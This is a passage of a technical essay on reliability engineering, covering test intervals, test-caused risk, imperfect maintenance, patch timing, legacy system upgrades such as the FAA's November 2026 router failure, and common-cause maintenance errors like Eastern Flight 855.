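*Optimum Test Intervals for Online Testing* (Lofgren, Varcolik and Vesely, 1981) derived the same interval for the NRC. The formula assumes that every test reveals every fault, repairs take no time, and demands come at random moments, including during tests. The approximation is accurate to within 10% if λT and τ/T are both below 0.05.

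With λ = 0.00001 per hour and τ = 2 hours, the best interval is about 632 hours, or 26 days. Decay and downtime then each make the pump unavailable 0.32% of the time. If ε is 0.005, the total is 1.13%, including 0.5% from ε that remains at any interval. The pump in the first section decays once in ten years and is out of service for four hours per test. Its best interval is 35 days, so its monthly schedule is about right.

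The interval doesn't have to be exact. Doubling or halving the best interval raises the sum of decay and downtime by only 25%. In one case from Lofgren and colleagues, the best interval is 447 hours, but any interval from 287 to 697 hours keeps the sum within 10% of its minimum.

This also helps when nobody knows the decay rate precisely. In their example, each test of a component takes four hours, and the decay rate is about 3 in a million per hour but could be three times higher or lower. The best test interval is 1,633 hours for the central estimate and ranges from 894 to 2,828 hours across the possible decay rates. If the engineers choose 1,633 hours and the decay rate turns out to be at the top of the range, unavailability is less than 20% above its minimum. At the central estimate, testing once a year would make unavailability nearly three times its minimum.

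The interval matters even less for a pair of pumps. If technicians test both pumps together every 632 hours, the chance that both have decayed averages (λT)²/3, or about 0.0013%. The shared valve error described in the first section makes a pair unavailable about 75 times as often.

### When a test can set off the harm

Now suppose that each test has a chance p of directly causing the harm that the safeguard should prevent. Measure time in years, and ignore test downtime for the moment. Demands come d times a year and cause harm if the safeguard is unavailable, while tests happen 1/T times a year:

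harm per year ≈ d(λT/2 + ε) + p/T

Setting the slope to zero gives T = √(2p/(dλ)), and the minimum harm rate is dε + √(2dλp). For a safeguard that decays once in a hundred years and is needed once in a hundred years, d = λ = 0.01. If p = 0.000001 and ε = 0.003, the best interval is about 0.14 years, or 52 days. The table gives the expected number of harms per million years.

| Interval | From decay | Directly from tests | From errors left behind | Total |
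|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 1 | 52 | 30 | 83 |
| 1 month | 4 | 12 | 30 | 46 |
| 52 days | 7 | 7 | 30 | 44 |
| 1 year | 50 | 1 | 30 | 81 |
| 5 years | 250 | 0.2 | 30 | 280 |

At the best interval, decay and direct harm together contribute 14 harms per million years, and errors left behind contribute 30. Halving ε would prevent 15 of those 30, which is more than anyone could prevent by adjusting the interval or even by eliminating the direct harm from tests. Once the interval is roughly right, the maintenance manager should focus on checking the work.

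If each test also takes the safeguard out of service for a time τ, the best interval becomes √(2(τ + p/d)/λ), so the direct harm from a test is equivalent to p/d of extra downtime. In this example p/d is 0.0001 years, or 53 minutes. For a safeguard needed only once in 10,000 years, the same one-in-a-million risk would be equivalent to more than three and a half days. Staff should test such a safeguard less often, because each test carries the same danger but protects against fewer demands.

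### Steam valves that can trip the reactor

In *Quantitative Evaluation of Surveillance Test Intervals Including Test-Caused Risks*, Kim, Martorell and colleagues (1992) made a similar calculation for the main steam valve test described earlier. These valves shut the steam pipes so that radioactive coolant cannot escape the containment. During a test, an operator's mistake or faulty equipment can trip the reactor.

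They estimated that one test in 15 causes a trip. In their risk model of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, about seven in ten million such trips end in core damage. Multiplying the two gives p, the chance that a test directly causes harm, as about 4.5 in a hundred million.

The risk from undetected valve faults is proportional to the interval between tests, while the risk from trips is inversely proportional to it. The two risks are equal at 54 days, where their sum is also smallest. Kim and colleagues call the test "risk-ineffective" at any shorter interval. A manager could misread that label as a reason to cancel the test, when the remedy is to do it less often.

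The total core-damage risk is about 6.1 in ten million per year with a test every 54 days, 7.0 at the usual 91 days and 9.6 at 150 days. The risk rises by 38% between 91 and 150 days, although they call the change marginal. They also advise against extending an interval by more than about a factor of two, because staff who seldom do a test are more likely to make mistakes, which would raise p.

The weakest number here is the estimate that one test in 15 causes a trip, which rests on three trips at 30 reactors in 1985. Thirty reactors testing quarterly would do 120 tests a year, so three trips would mean one test in 40. The published estimate is higher because it combines two sources with different trip rates. Tests caused three of the nine trips of the relevant kind, and the calculation applies this one-third share to the risk model's rate of 0.8 such trips per reactor per year. Nine trips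 at 30 reactors is a rate of only 0.3.

If one test in 40 causes a trip, the best time between tests falls from 54 days to 33. That trip rate is uncertain because it is based on only three events. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about one trip in 190 tests to one in 14, which gives a best time between tests of 15 to 57 days. At least one reactor in the data tested its valves every two weeks, which was probably too often.

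Choi and Jiang modelled the same trade-off in a shutdown system of the Canadian CANDU reactor, where the test interval affects both dead channels and false trips. *Risk-Informed Optimization of Surveillance Test Intervals* (Sirén and Jänkälä, 2016) also addresses it, using risk estimates to rebalance the testing schedule at the Loviisa plant in Finland.

### Damage that the next test does not reveal

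In the formulas above, ε does not affect the best interval because each error lasts only until the next test reveals it. Some damage, such as wear or a closed valve that a bypass test misses, lasts longer. In 1979 Butler published a model of hazardous inspections, and Wattanapanom and Shaw published one in which tests hasten failure.

In a simplified model, the pump is tested every T hours, each test adds w to its chance of failing when needed, and only an overhaul every L hours removes the damage. The added chance is nw after n tests and averages wL/(2T) between overhauls. The lasting damage is therefore equivalent to wL/2 hours of extra downtime per test.

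Even rare damage of this kind matters. If one test in 10,000 leaves a fault that later tests miss, and overhauls are five years apart, each test adds about 2.2 hours of extra downtime on average. This raises the best interval for the pump with two-hour tests from 632 hours to 915. A test that exercised the whole flow path would remove this extra downtime.

Kim and colleagues also studied wear in emergency diesel generators, using failure data from earlier studies. They considered a test worthwhile as long as the accumulated wear added less risk than the faults that arise between tests. By this rule, monthly tests are worthwhile for about five years after an overhaul and quarterly tests for about 28 years.

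The rule is a poor guide for choosing between schedules. Quarterly tests satisfy it for longer, which seems to favour them, but this is partly because they leave faults hidden for three times as long, so more wear has to build up to outweigh the hidden faults. The paper's parameter values imply that, five years after an overhaul, hidden faults and test wear together make the generator unavailable 1.4% of the time with monthly tests and 2.6% with quarterly ones, and that monthly testing remains better for about 23 years.

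### Parts that wear out, and repairs that only partly work

The discussion so far has used a constant decay rate. As the fuel pump example showed, routine replacement helps only if the failure rate rises with age. In *Optimum Preventive Maintenance Policies*, Barlow and Hunter (1960) looked for schedules that would keep equipment running as much of the time as possible.

One of their policies is to replace an item every T hours and give it only "minimal repair" if it fails in between. A minimal repair, such as fitting a new hose to an old car, gets the item working again but leaves its failure rate unchanged. Nakagawa (1981), in *A Summary of Periodic Replacement with Minimal Repair at Failure*, restates the policy in terms of cost. If c₁ is the cost of a failure and its repair, and c₂ is the cost of a planned replacement, the average cost per hour is c₁ times the expected number of failures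 in T hours, plus c₂, all divided by T.

For a Weibull distribution like that of the NIST fuel pump in the first section, the expected number of failures is (T/8000)^k. The cost is lowest when T = 8000 × [c₂/(c₁(k − 1))]^(1/k) hours.

If a fraction ε of replacements leave a fault that soon makes the pump fail, each replacement costs c₂ + εc₁ on average, and the best interval lengthens to 8000 × [(c₂/c₁ + ε)/(k − 1)]^(1/k). The table assumes that a planned replacement costs a fifth as much as a failure and that the pump runs 800 hours a year.

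| k | Failure rate with age | Best interval if ε = 0 | Best interval if ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | falls | never replace | never replace |
| 1 | constant | never replace | never replace |
| 1.1 | rises slowly | 18.8 years | 27.1 years |
| 1.5 | rises | 5.4 years | 7.1 years |
| 3 | rises steeply | 4.6 years | 5.3 years |

Bad replacements lengthen the best interval between replacements in every case where replacement is worthwhile. They matter most when a pump's failure rate rises only slightly with age, because the owner then gains little from a new one.

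Real maintenance is often neither a complete renewal nor a minimal repair. In *Condition based maintenance policies under imperfect maintenance at scheduled and unscheduled opportunities*, Drent, Kapodistria and Resing (2019) give the example of a technician who misidentifies the cause of a problem and fixes the wrong thing. In *Imperfect repair*, Brown and Proschan (1983) modelled repairs that, by chance, either make a failed device as good as new or leave it as old as it was. They proved that if a new device has a rising failure rate, the time between successive perfect repairs has one too. Unreliable repairs therefore do not remove the wear-out that makes replacement worthwhile.

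Nakagawa applied the same idea to scheduled maintenance. If half of all overhauls of the k = 1.5 pump achieve nothing and the rest make it as good as new, the best interval falls from 5.4 years to 3.9. A manager therefore needs to know whether poor maintenance is ineffective or harmful before changing the interval, because ineffective maintenance is a reason to shorten it and harmful maintenance is a reason to lengthen it.

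A third approach, which Kijima developed in 1989, gives an item a "virtual age" that maintenance can partly reverse. *A general approach to optimal imperfect maintenance activities of a repairable equipment* (Mullor, Mulero and Trottini, 2024) compares two models of this type. In one, maintenance removes a share of the age gained since the last service, and in the other, a share of the item's total age.

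The difference grows over time. If a yearly service removes half of the past year's ageing, a valve has an effective age of five years after ten years and keeps getting older. If the service removes half of the valve's total effective age, that age eventually settles into a cycle, rising from one year to two between services and returning to one at each service. The owner of the first valve will eventually have to replace it, while the owner of the second can keep servicing it indefinitely.

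Mullor and colleagues point out that engineers usually don't know how effective maintenance is, although many studies treat it as known. Their method estimates this effectiveness from failure records and uses the data to select a model for each component. They applied it to ten years of records from eight motor-operated safety valves at a nuclear plant. With so few valves, the data may not clearly favour one model.

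In these versions, maintenance can only help or do nothing. *Optimal Preventive Maintenance Policies for Repairable Systems* (1981) describes a less optimistic case, in which each repair improves the system but the failure rate climbs with the number of repairs. Nakagawa also considered repairs that make an item effectively older than it was before the failure, but found it very difficult to draw general conclusions about the best policy for them.

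### How long to wait before installing a patch

A pump needs regular tests, but an administrator installs a given security patch only once, so the administrator must choose how long to wait. Waiting gives other users time to discover any faults in the patch, but it also gives attackers time to exploit the vulnerability it fixes.

In *Timing the Application of Security Patches for Optimal Uptime*, Beattie, Arnold and colleagues (2002) advised administrators to install a patch once the expected cost of a break-in reaches the expected cost of a bad patch. The expected cost of a break-in rises as attackers learn about the flaw, while that of a bad patch falls as users report problems.

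Shostack and his co-authors examined 136 entries in a public catalogue of security flaws, of which 112 had a patch. Vendors later revised or withdrew 20 of those patches (18%). Half of the problems became public within 17.5 days, but the slowest took 500 days. Three of the replacement patches were also faulty. Shostack later summarised the result as about one patch in six, with most replacements within about 30 days.

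New reports of bad patches became noticeably rarer after about ten days and again after about thirty, so the researchers recommended waiting one of those two periods before installing a patch. They acknowledged that they would need more data to rule out chance. They also noted that the advice would work much less well if everyone followed it, because somebody has to install a bad patch before anyone can report it.

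The crossing rule minimizes total risk only when the curves have a particular shape, as they did for the steam valves. An administrator should instead wait to patch as long as another day reduces the risk of a bad patch by more than it increases the risk of a break-in.

The table compares the two rules. It assumes that 18% of patches are harmful, that half of the harmful ones are exposed every 17.5 days, and that a break-in costs ten times as much as a bad patch.

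| Chance of a break-in per day without the patch | Wait until the curves cross | Wait with the lowest total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 29 days | 32 days |
| 0.05% | 18 days | 9 days |
| 0.1% | 11 days | none |
| 1% | 2 days | none |

At a daily risk of 0.1%, the administrator should patch at once. Following the crossing rule would mean waiting 11 days, which raises the expected cost by about a quarter.

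### Whether AI has made waiting obsolete

Beattie and colleagues left each administrator to estimate the chance of a break-in, which now varies enormously between flaws. For the PHP flaws of October 2026, attacks began before the fix existed, so waiting any longer was a mistake. The Beattie model also leaves out the other option PHP operators had, taking the service offline.

By VulnCheck's counts, however, attackers used only about 1.4% of the flaws disclosed in 2026, and about 39% of first attacks in the first half of the year came within a month of publication. These figures suggest that a randomly chosen flaw carries a risk of about 0.018% per day in its first month, even if attackers reach every organisation that hasn't patched. That is close to the risk in the top row of the table, where the best wait is about a month.

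If a break-in costs more than about 40 times as much as a bad patch, the administrator should install even the average patch immediately. If only 7% of patches are harmful, as Capers Jones estimated, the threshold falls to about 16 times. Many organisations that hold customer data are probably above both thresholds.

AI could lower these thresholds further by making published flaws easier to exploit, although attackers were not noticeably faster in early 2026 than in 2025. If attackers used 14% of flaws instead of 1.4%, the forty-fold threshold would drop to fourfold, and few organisations could justify waiting.

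A fixed wait of ten or thirty days before patching is no longer sound advice for flaws that attackers already use or are likely to use soon, though the reasoning behind it still applies to other flaws. An organisation that first tries each patch on a few of its own machines may find a fault within hours instead of weeks, in which case a much shorter wait brings most of the benefit.

### How poorly ε and p are known

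Few organisations have enough data to put reliable numbers into these formulas. Suppose inspectors find three errors after 1,000 tests. The best estimate of ε is 0.003, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.0088. Over that range, in the example with one demand per century, errors left behind would cause between 6 and 88 harms per million years. Testing a single pump 1,000 times at monthly intervals would take 83 years. Engineers can combine records from many pumps, but then they average over different crews and procedures. The records also omit errors that nobody noticed.

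The chance that a test directly causes harm, p, is even harder to measure. To show with 95% confidence that p is below one in a million, a plant would need about three million tests without harm. Analysts therefore multiply the chance of a smaller event, such as a trip, by a modelled chance that it leads to disaster. The steam valve study shows how uncertain even the chance of the smaller event can be.

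When p is uncertain, the planner should use the average of the plausible values, because expected harm is proportional to p. Suppose p in the earlier example is equally likely to be one in a hundred million, one in a million or one in ten thousand. The middle value gives an interval of 52 days. The average, about 34 in a million, gives an interval of ten months and cuts the expected harm from decay and testing to a third of what it would be at 52 days. Nearly all of this average comes from the highest value. If engineers could rule that value out, the best interval would fall to about five weeks.

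## Choosing between freezing and updating an old control system

A plant may test a pump hundreds of times, which gives its staff some idea of how often a test goes wrong. But it may replace the controls that start the pump only once in forty years, so its staff have little experience of how that can go wrong. Many owners therefore prefer to freeze an old control system, which means replacing failed parts with identical ones and changing nothing else.

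Freezing has advantages. A program that has run for thirty years has already been through most of the common situations, and its operators know how to work around the remaining faults. Adams found at IBM that users meet a program's most troublesome bugs early, so later fixes bring less benefit. An unchanged program also gains no new bugs. If it isn't connected to a network, an attacker must find a physical way to reach it.

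### What still changes when the software doesn't

The hardware of a frozen control system keeps ageing. Suppose a system has 40 identical circuit cards, each of which fails once in 50 years on average, and the owner bought 20 spares before the manufacturer stopped making them. About 16 cards will fail in the next 20 years, and there is an 87% chance that the spares will last that long. If ageing doubles the failure rate, the chance drops below 2%. If the spares run out, the owner may have to replace the whole system in a hurry.

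The people who understand the system also retire. If it never changes, their successors get no practice in changing it, so a long freeze makes the eventual update riskier.

Frozen software can also fail because the world around it changes. Many older programs store the time as the number of seconds since the start of 1970, in a format that will reach its limit on 19 January 2038. If all of a safeguard's backups run the same program, they could all fail in the same second.

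The European rocket Ariane 5 failed for a similar reason on its first flight, in June 1996. Its engineers had reused guidance software that worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed faster, which produced a number too large for the space the program had set aside. The backup computer ran the same software and had just shut down for the same reason. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds after launch.

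### The FAA ground stop of 13 November 2026

Besides regulating aviation, the FAA runs US air traffic control. Its 22 en route centres direct aircraft at high altitude. A contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the telecommunications network that links the centres to radars and radio antennas.

The FAA could hardly have frozen this network. *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (Hanson, 2026) quotes L3Harris calling the copper lines "increasingly unsupportable". *FAA Air Traffic Ground Stop Investigation* (Burke, 2026) reports that the FAA spends about $1 billion a year sustaining a network from the 1980s. Some of the network's Cisco routers date from 2001 to 2006. L3Harris was replacing the old routers with Juniper equipment and had finished more than 70% of the planned conversion from copper to fibre.

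One of the remaining sites was a radio facility in El Dorado, Arkansas. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) describes what happened there, based on testimony to Congress by Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA. Technicians tried to install a new router on 21 October and failed. When they returned on 13 November, the router again had trouble configuring itself, because of a fault in the main fibre line. The technician, unaware of the fault, "ultimately forced it through", Bedford said. This flooded a backup copper line with messages, and the flood spread across the network.

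The flood was about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds, according to CP24's *Cause of U.S. FAA systems failure that grounded flights nationwide identified* (2026). It destabilised the FAA's older network equipment, though modern equipment can easily handle 250 attempts a second. From about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, radio and radar became unreliable at 17 of the 22 centres, at times on both the primary and backup lines. The FAA ordered a nationwide ground stop as a precaution, and traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m. By the agency's count, airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights, though not all because of the stop.

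The network recovered after L3Harris blocked traffic from El Dorado and from a radar site in Amarillo, Texas. According to MPR News, a second router, installed in Texas a few weeks earlier, also malfunctioned.

The work took place on a Friday afternoon, one of the busiest times of the week. *Transportation Secretary Unable to Explain Why Air Traffic Control Systems Were Updated* (Tangermann, 2026) cites a journalist who had been in touch with 60 controllers and said that such work normally happens midweek, in the middle of the night. Working at night would have disrupted far fewer flights, though it would not have prevented the flood.

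### Four explanations of the flood

The companies and officials involved have explained the failure differently. Burke (2026) interviewed Antonio Neri, who runs Juniper's owner, Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), in *CEO Antonio Neri Says HPE Circuit To Packet Device Worked ‘As Configured’*. L3Harris published a statement a week later. ABC News' *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control* (2026) compares Bedford's testimony with that of Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy, who spoke a day later.

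| Who | Explanation | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| HPE, 23 November | The device worked as the installer had configured it, but with an unnecessary feature, multicasting, switched on | Why 68 similar devices caused no trouble |
| L3Harris, 30 November | Two types of router were incompatible, and a recent switch from copper to fibre made this worse | Whether tests before the installation should have revealed it |
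| Bedford, 1 December | A bad installation on a faulty fibre line set off the flood | Why a router in Texas also malfunctioned |
| Duffy, 2 December | L3Harris configured the router wrongly, creating a "loop of data", and monitored the network poorly | Which setting was wrong |

These explanations are mostly compatible. The new device may have sent multicast messages, which go to many receivers at once, that the old routers could not handle, while the fibre fault diverted traffic onto the backup line. Poor monitoring would then help explain why the disruption lasted for hours.

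No single cause seems enough to explain the failure. After the ground stop, the FAA switched off multicasting on more than 60 similar devices, so it had presumably been on at those sites without causing a flood. A fibre fault in Arkansas also does not explain why a router in Texas malfunctioned.

How to prevent another flood at the sites L3Harris has yet to convert depends on which explanation is correct. If forcing the installation caused the flood, technicians can reduce the risk by stopping whenever a router fails to configure itself. If the routers are incompatible, even a careful technician could set off another flood until somebody changes the software or the settings.

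The investigation is continuing. Bedford called the bad installation the "preliminary" root cause, according to ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026). After Duffy testified, his department asked its inspector general to investigate L3Harris's testing, installation and monitoring, according to ABC News' *Transportation Secretary to reveal cause of nationwide ground stop to Senators* (2026). L3Harris welcomed the investigation. Duffy admitted that the FAA had supervised the contractor too little, and said people with the necessary skills had been hard to find.

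### What the earlier upgrades prove

L3Harris says it has completed similar upgrades at thousands of sites without disrupting air traffic control. In its written statement, it makes the slightly weaker claim that the conversions went ahead "largely without service interruption". Even so, the failure rate per site appears to have been very low.

But the FAA still has 30% of the work left. The first 70% produced one nationwide failure, so if every site carried the same risk, the expected number of further failures would be about 0.43, which means roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one more. A single failure is a poor basis for an estimate, and the precautions since November should have lowered the risk. Even so, thousands of successful installations do not make the rest of the project safe when one bad installation can disrupt the whole country.

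The FAA has also paused installations of Juniper devices. Airways Magazine's *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* found no announcement by 2 December that they had resumed. L3Harris had asked the router manufacturer for a software change but had not said that it had received one.

A pause gives investigators time, but it leaves the network partly old and partly new. If L3Harris is right about the incompatibility, that mixture is the hazard. Duffy said in November that the new routers had kept working while the old ones became overloaded, which supports finishing the conversion once engineers understand the fault.

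### Spacecraft that nobody can visit

L3Harris could block the traffic from El Dorado and send the router to a laboratory, but operators can't do the same with a spacecraft, so one bad update can end a mission. The fatal-change chance, q, is the probability that a change ends in an unrecoverable loss.

NASA's Viking 1 lander had been working on Mars for six years when controllers sent it new software in November 1982 to get more out of its ageing batteries. The update overwrote data the lander used to point its antenna at Earth, and NASA never regained contact.

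The Mars Global Surveyor orbiter was lost after an attempt to correct an earlier update. Its two control computers held slightly different settings, and in June 2006 controllers sent a command to make them match, but the command wrote to the wrong places in memory. The error had no effect until November, when the spacecraft was moving its solar panels and its software wrongly registered that one had jammed. The spacecraft then turned to a position where the sun overheated a battery. The software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and stopped charging the battery properly, and the orbiter soon ran out of power.

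By contrast, an update saved Voyager 1. In November 2023, 46 years after its launch, the probe began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to a chip that held about 3% of one computer's memory. No free space was large enough for the lost code, so they split it, stored the pieces in different places and corrected the references between them. They sent the first part in April 2024, and Voyager 1 soon returned readable data about its own condition. By June, all four of its working science instruments were returning usable data.

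The engineers had much less to lose with Voyager 1. Suppose a spacecraft would work for five more years if left alone, and an update has a 2% chance (q) of destroying it. To make up for that risk, the update must add at least five weeks to the expected working life of a spacecraft that survives it. If the spacecraft is already useless, even an update that will probably destroy it may be worth trying.

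A spacecraft can also carry its own protection against bad commands. In July 2023, controllers accidentally pointed Voyager 2's antenna away from Earth. They restored contact two weeks later with a powerful signal, but the probe would have realigned its antenna automatically in October anyway.

### Options between freezing and replacing everything

An owner can isolate the old system by disconnecting it from other networks. For decades, the US Air Force ran a command system for its nuclear forces on 1970s IBM computers with eight-inch floppy disks. An officer in charge of it argued that nobody could hack a machine that has no internet address. But GAO reported in 2016 that spare parts were hard to find. In 2019, the Air Force replaced the disks with solid-state storage but kept the old computers.

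Isolation does not stop a control system from ageing, and attackers can sometimes get around it. The Stuxnet malware, which damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant, probably reached the isolated control computers on USB sticks. Maintenance staff can also bring in malware with their laptops and software, so an isolated system is still exposed whenever somebody works on it.

Engineers can also keep the trusted old logic and wrap it in a new interface that lets it communicate with modern equipment. Neri describes the device at El Dorado this way, as a simple bridge between the FAA's old circuits and modern data networks. A wrapper can fail by passing on traffic that the old equipment was never built to handle. Engineers can reduce this risk by limiting how many messages it passes on per second and by testing it with broken lines as well as working ones.

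Running the old and new systems side by side lets staff compare their outputs before relying on the new one. If the safeguard shuts down a plant, somebody must decide what happens when the two systems disagree. Suppose each system, independently of the other, is unavailable 1% of the time and causes a false shutdown once in ten years. If either system can shut down the plant, the safeguard is unavailable only 0.01% of the time, but false shutdowns happen about once every five years. Requiring both to agree would prevent most false shutdowns but leave the safeguard unavailable about 2% of the time.

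| Rule for shutting down | Both systems together fail when needed | False shutdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Either system can act alone | 0.01% of the time | One in five years |
| Both systems must agree | About 2% of the time | Almost none |

The second rule makes the plant less safe than either system alone. The first is much safer, as long as false shutdowns do little harm and the systems do not share sensors or power supplies. Running both systems also means paying for two sets of spare parts and skills, which tempts owners to neglect the old system before the new one is proven. Even a well-maintained backup can spread a fault, as the copper line at El Dorado apparently did.

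Replacing a system piece by piece limits the damage a single error can do, especially with a staged rollout and a tested rollback. The Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina converted its three reactors to digital protection systems one at a time between 2011 and 2013. The old analogue equipment was becoming hard to support, and digital equipment can check itself continuously, so it needs fewer manual tests. But the separate channels that protect a reactor can all fail together if they run the same faulty software, so Duke Energy, which runs the plant, added a separate way to start emergency cooling.

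Gradual replacement can also create combinations of old and new parts that nobody has tested. If a system has ten parts and engineers can replace them in any order, there are 1,022 possible combinations. A fixed order reduces that to nine, which engineers could test. The owner also needs enough money to finish, because a project that stalls halfway leaves one of these combinations in service for years.

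### Questions that decide the choice

- **How long will the spare parts and the experts last?** If the spares will last ten years and a replacement takes eight, the owner has two years to decide. For a nuclear plant, the replacement time includes the regulator's review, which took about two years for Oconee's final application.
- **Can attackers reach the system?** If it has a network connection and nobody can patch it, freezing it without isolating it is hard to defend.
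- **What will change around it?** Engineers should look for new equipment, heavier traffic and dates that the software cannot handle.
- **Is there a safe state to fall back on during the work?** The FAA could keep aircraft on the ground, but a reactor needs cooling even after it shuts down.
- **Can staff undo the change if communications fail?** A rollback command is useless if the change has cut off the only way to send it.
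- **How long must old and new equipment work together?** The longer this lasts, the more important it is to test the mixture under faults and heavy traffic.
- **Who can stop the work after a failed attempt?** At El Dorado, 23 days passed between the failed installation and the forced one, yet the technician still did not know that the fibre line was faulty. If nobody has time to find out why the first attempt failed, the owner is not ready to make a second.

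## Carrying out a change so that one error does not disable every backup

On 5 May 1983, an Eastern Air Lines Lockheed L-1011 left Miami for Nassau with 172 people aboard. About twenty minutes later the oil pressure in the centre engine fell, so the crew shut that engine down and turned back. Soon the oil gauges for all three engines read zero. The crew suspected that the gauges were faulty, because the captain thought the odds of three engines running out of oil together were "one in millions". Then both wing engines stopped. The aircraft descended without power from about 13,000 feet to 4,000 feet before the crew restarted the centre engine and landed safely in Miami.

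NTSB's *Eastern L-1011 Flight 855 Accident Report* (1984) traces the oil loss to work on the engines the night before. Two mechanics had replaced each engine's chip detector, a magnetic plug that collects metal particles from the oil to warn of wear. Two rubber seals keep oil from leaking past the plug. The mechanics normally took detectors with the seals already on from a cabinet in the foreman's office. That night the cabinet was empty, so one of them took three from the stockroom, which had no seals but were tagged as serviceable. He fitted two of them to the wing engines by feel, and his colleague fitted the third to the centre engine. Neither checked for seals. They turned each engine with its starter for about ten seconds and saw no leak, but Eastern later found that a leak takes about twenty seconds to show.

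The detectors were a safeguard. After a series of engine failures, the manufacturer had recommended inspecting them every 25 flight hours instead of every 250. The more frequent inspections gave mechanics many more chances to make a mistake.

### How a repeated error cancels redundancy

If the three errors had been independent, the captain's estimate would have been far too pessimistic. Eastern had changed more than 100,000 detectors since October 1981, with 11 known incidents before this flight, or about one per 9,000 changes. At that rate, independent errors would affect all three engines about once in 700 billion visits, and Eastern had made only about 33,000. Each earlier mistake had affected one engine, but this time all three detectors had come without seals from the same stockroom.

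The same arithmetic applies to a pair of standby pumps. Suppose technicians service both pumps, and each job has a 1% chance of leaving its pump faulty. The table shows how often both pumps end up faulty, depending on how likely the technicians are to repeat an error they made on the first pump.

| Chance of repeating the first error | No test between the jobs | A test catches nine in ten first errors before the second job |
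|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent errors) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100% (for example, a bad batch of parts) | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |

In the middle row, a test between the jobs makes up for the tendency to repeat errors, but only if the technicians find out why the first pump failed its test and correct the cause before they touch the second.

Testing both pumps after both jobs could reduce the final risk just as much. But until those tests, there would be a one-in-a-thousand chance that neither pump worked. This risk matters most when the tests have to wait, for instance until the plant is hot.

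### Planning the work and its test together

A planner can start by listing what the jobs on the two backups will share, such as the technician, the instructions, the spare parts and the test equipment. Any of these can introduce the same error into both backups.

Andersson and Liwång (1985), in *Human Errors in Test and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plants*, recommended going through procedures to find steps where people are likely to make mistakes. The planner can then remove the cause of the error or add a later step that would reveal it. If neither is practical, someone else can check the work. The search takes a lot of time, so they advised doing it only for tasks vital to safety.

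The test belongs in the same plan as the work because its design depends on what the technicians will disturb. In Laakso's study, the underlying cause of 18 of the 34 common-cause failures at Loviisa was poor planning of the work or of the checks that followed. At Olkiluoto, a proper review of the start-up tests would have been the best organisational defence in seven of the 14 cases.

A plan also has to match how people do the job. In December 1981, after the first few incidents, Eastern told mechanics to fit new seals every time and to check for leaks. But the detectors usually arrived with seals on, so the mechanics got used to signing for a step they had not done. Nine more incidents followed before Flight 855. Each time, managers concluded that the instructions were sound and the mechanic was at fault.

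### One backup at a time

Before technicians take the first pump out of service, they should test the second, because the plant will depend on it alone. They then work on the first pump, test it and return it to service before they start on the second.

This order can stop an error from spreading even if nobody foresaw it. *Provision Against Common-cause Failures by Improving Testing* (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2022) reviews 59 events in which poor testing let faults persist in backup equipment. At one plant, engineers modified check valves, which let water flow in only one direction, in both of two parallel systems. A locking device broke and the valves no longer stayed closed. According to the report, a backflow test on the first system would have prevented the failure in the second.

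Working on one pump at a time means the plant spends longer with reduced protection. Suppose each job takes a day and each pump is otherwise unavailable 0.9% of the time, as in the first section. Doing the jobs separately leaves the plant with one pump for two days, and on average that pump will be unavailable for about 26 minutes of that time. Doing both jobs at once leaves the plant with no pump for a whole day. Separating the jobs is therefore much safer if the plant needs the pumps during the work. If it does not need them, the main reason to separate the jobs is to avoid repeating an error.

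Laakso reports that one of the Finnish plants moved work on parallel equipment to different weeks. For any exception, the control room must check how the jobs might affect each other. But a week's gap achieves little if nobody tests the first item during that week, or if the test cannot detect the error.

### Different people and different methods

A technician who misremembers a torque setting will probably use the wrong value on both pumps, but a second technician working on one of them may remember it correctly. Aviation regulators apply this idea to extended operations (ETOPS), in which twin-engine aircraft fly long routes over water or remote land and can be three hours or more from an airport.

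The US federal rules in eCFR's *Maintenance, Preventive Maintenance, and Alterations* bar an airline from servicing the same or similar critical systems in one maintenance visit if a mistake could make such a system fail. If the airline cannot avoid this, a different technician must work on each system, or a second qualified person must directly supervise one technician working on both. In either case, a qualified person must test the work afterwards on the ground and, where the airline's programme requires it, in flight.

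The exception exists partly because full separation is expensive. In a correction to the rule, *Air carrier certification and operations*, the FAA acknowledged that its first wording would have forced airlines to schedule a separate visit for every critical system.

Under the exception, a second technician protects against the first one's slips and habits, but not against an assumption they share. If Eastern's two mechanics had each fitted one of those detectors to a twin-engine aircraft, they would have met the requirement for different technicians, and both engines would still have leaked.

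The ETOPS maintenance rules don't cover aircraft with more than two engines. In *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007), the FAA accepted that modern engines are reliable enough, and the extra engines sufficient, to protect these aircraft. That argument is reasonable if engines fail independently, but having three engines did not protect Flight 855 from an error that affected all of them.

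It is also hard to tell how much the separation rule has helped. The FAA reports that engines on twin-engine ETOPS flights now shut down less than half as often as in the 1980s. But manufacturers improved the engines during the same period, and airlines adopted several other ETOPS precautions along with separation.

Using different tools can reveal errors that go unnoticed when only the people change. In one nuclear case, the equipment for setting a group of safety valves used the wrong scaling factor, so staff set every valve to open at too low a pressure. They discovered the error only when they replaced the equipment with a new type. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency recommended using different equipment to set different valves.

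Bringing in more people also creates handovers, which can cause accidents. Hobbs describes a 1991 crash at Eagle Lake, Texas, that killed 14 people. One shift had removed screws from the aircraft's tail and left the job unfinished without recording it. The next shift signed the aircraft back into service with the screws missing. Giving each technician a complete job on one backup is usually safer than splitting both jobs between them.

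### Having someone else inspect the work

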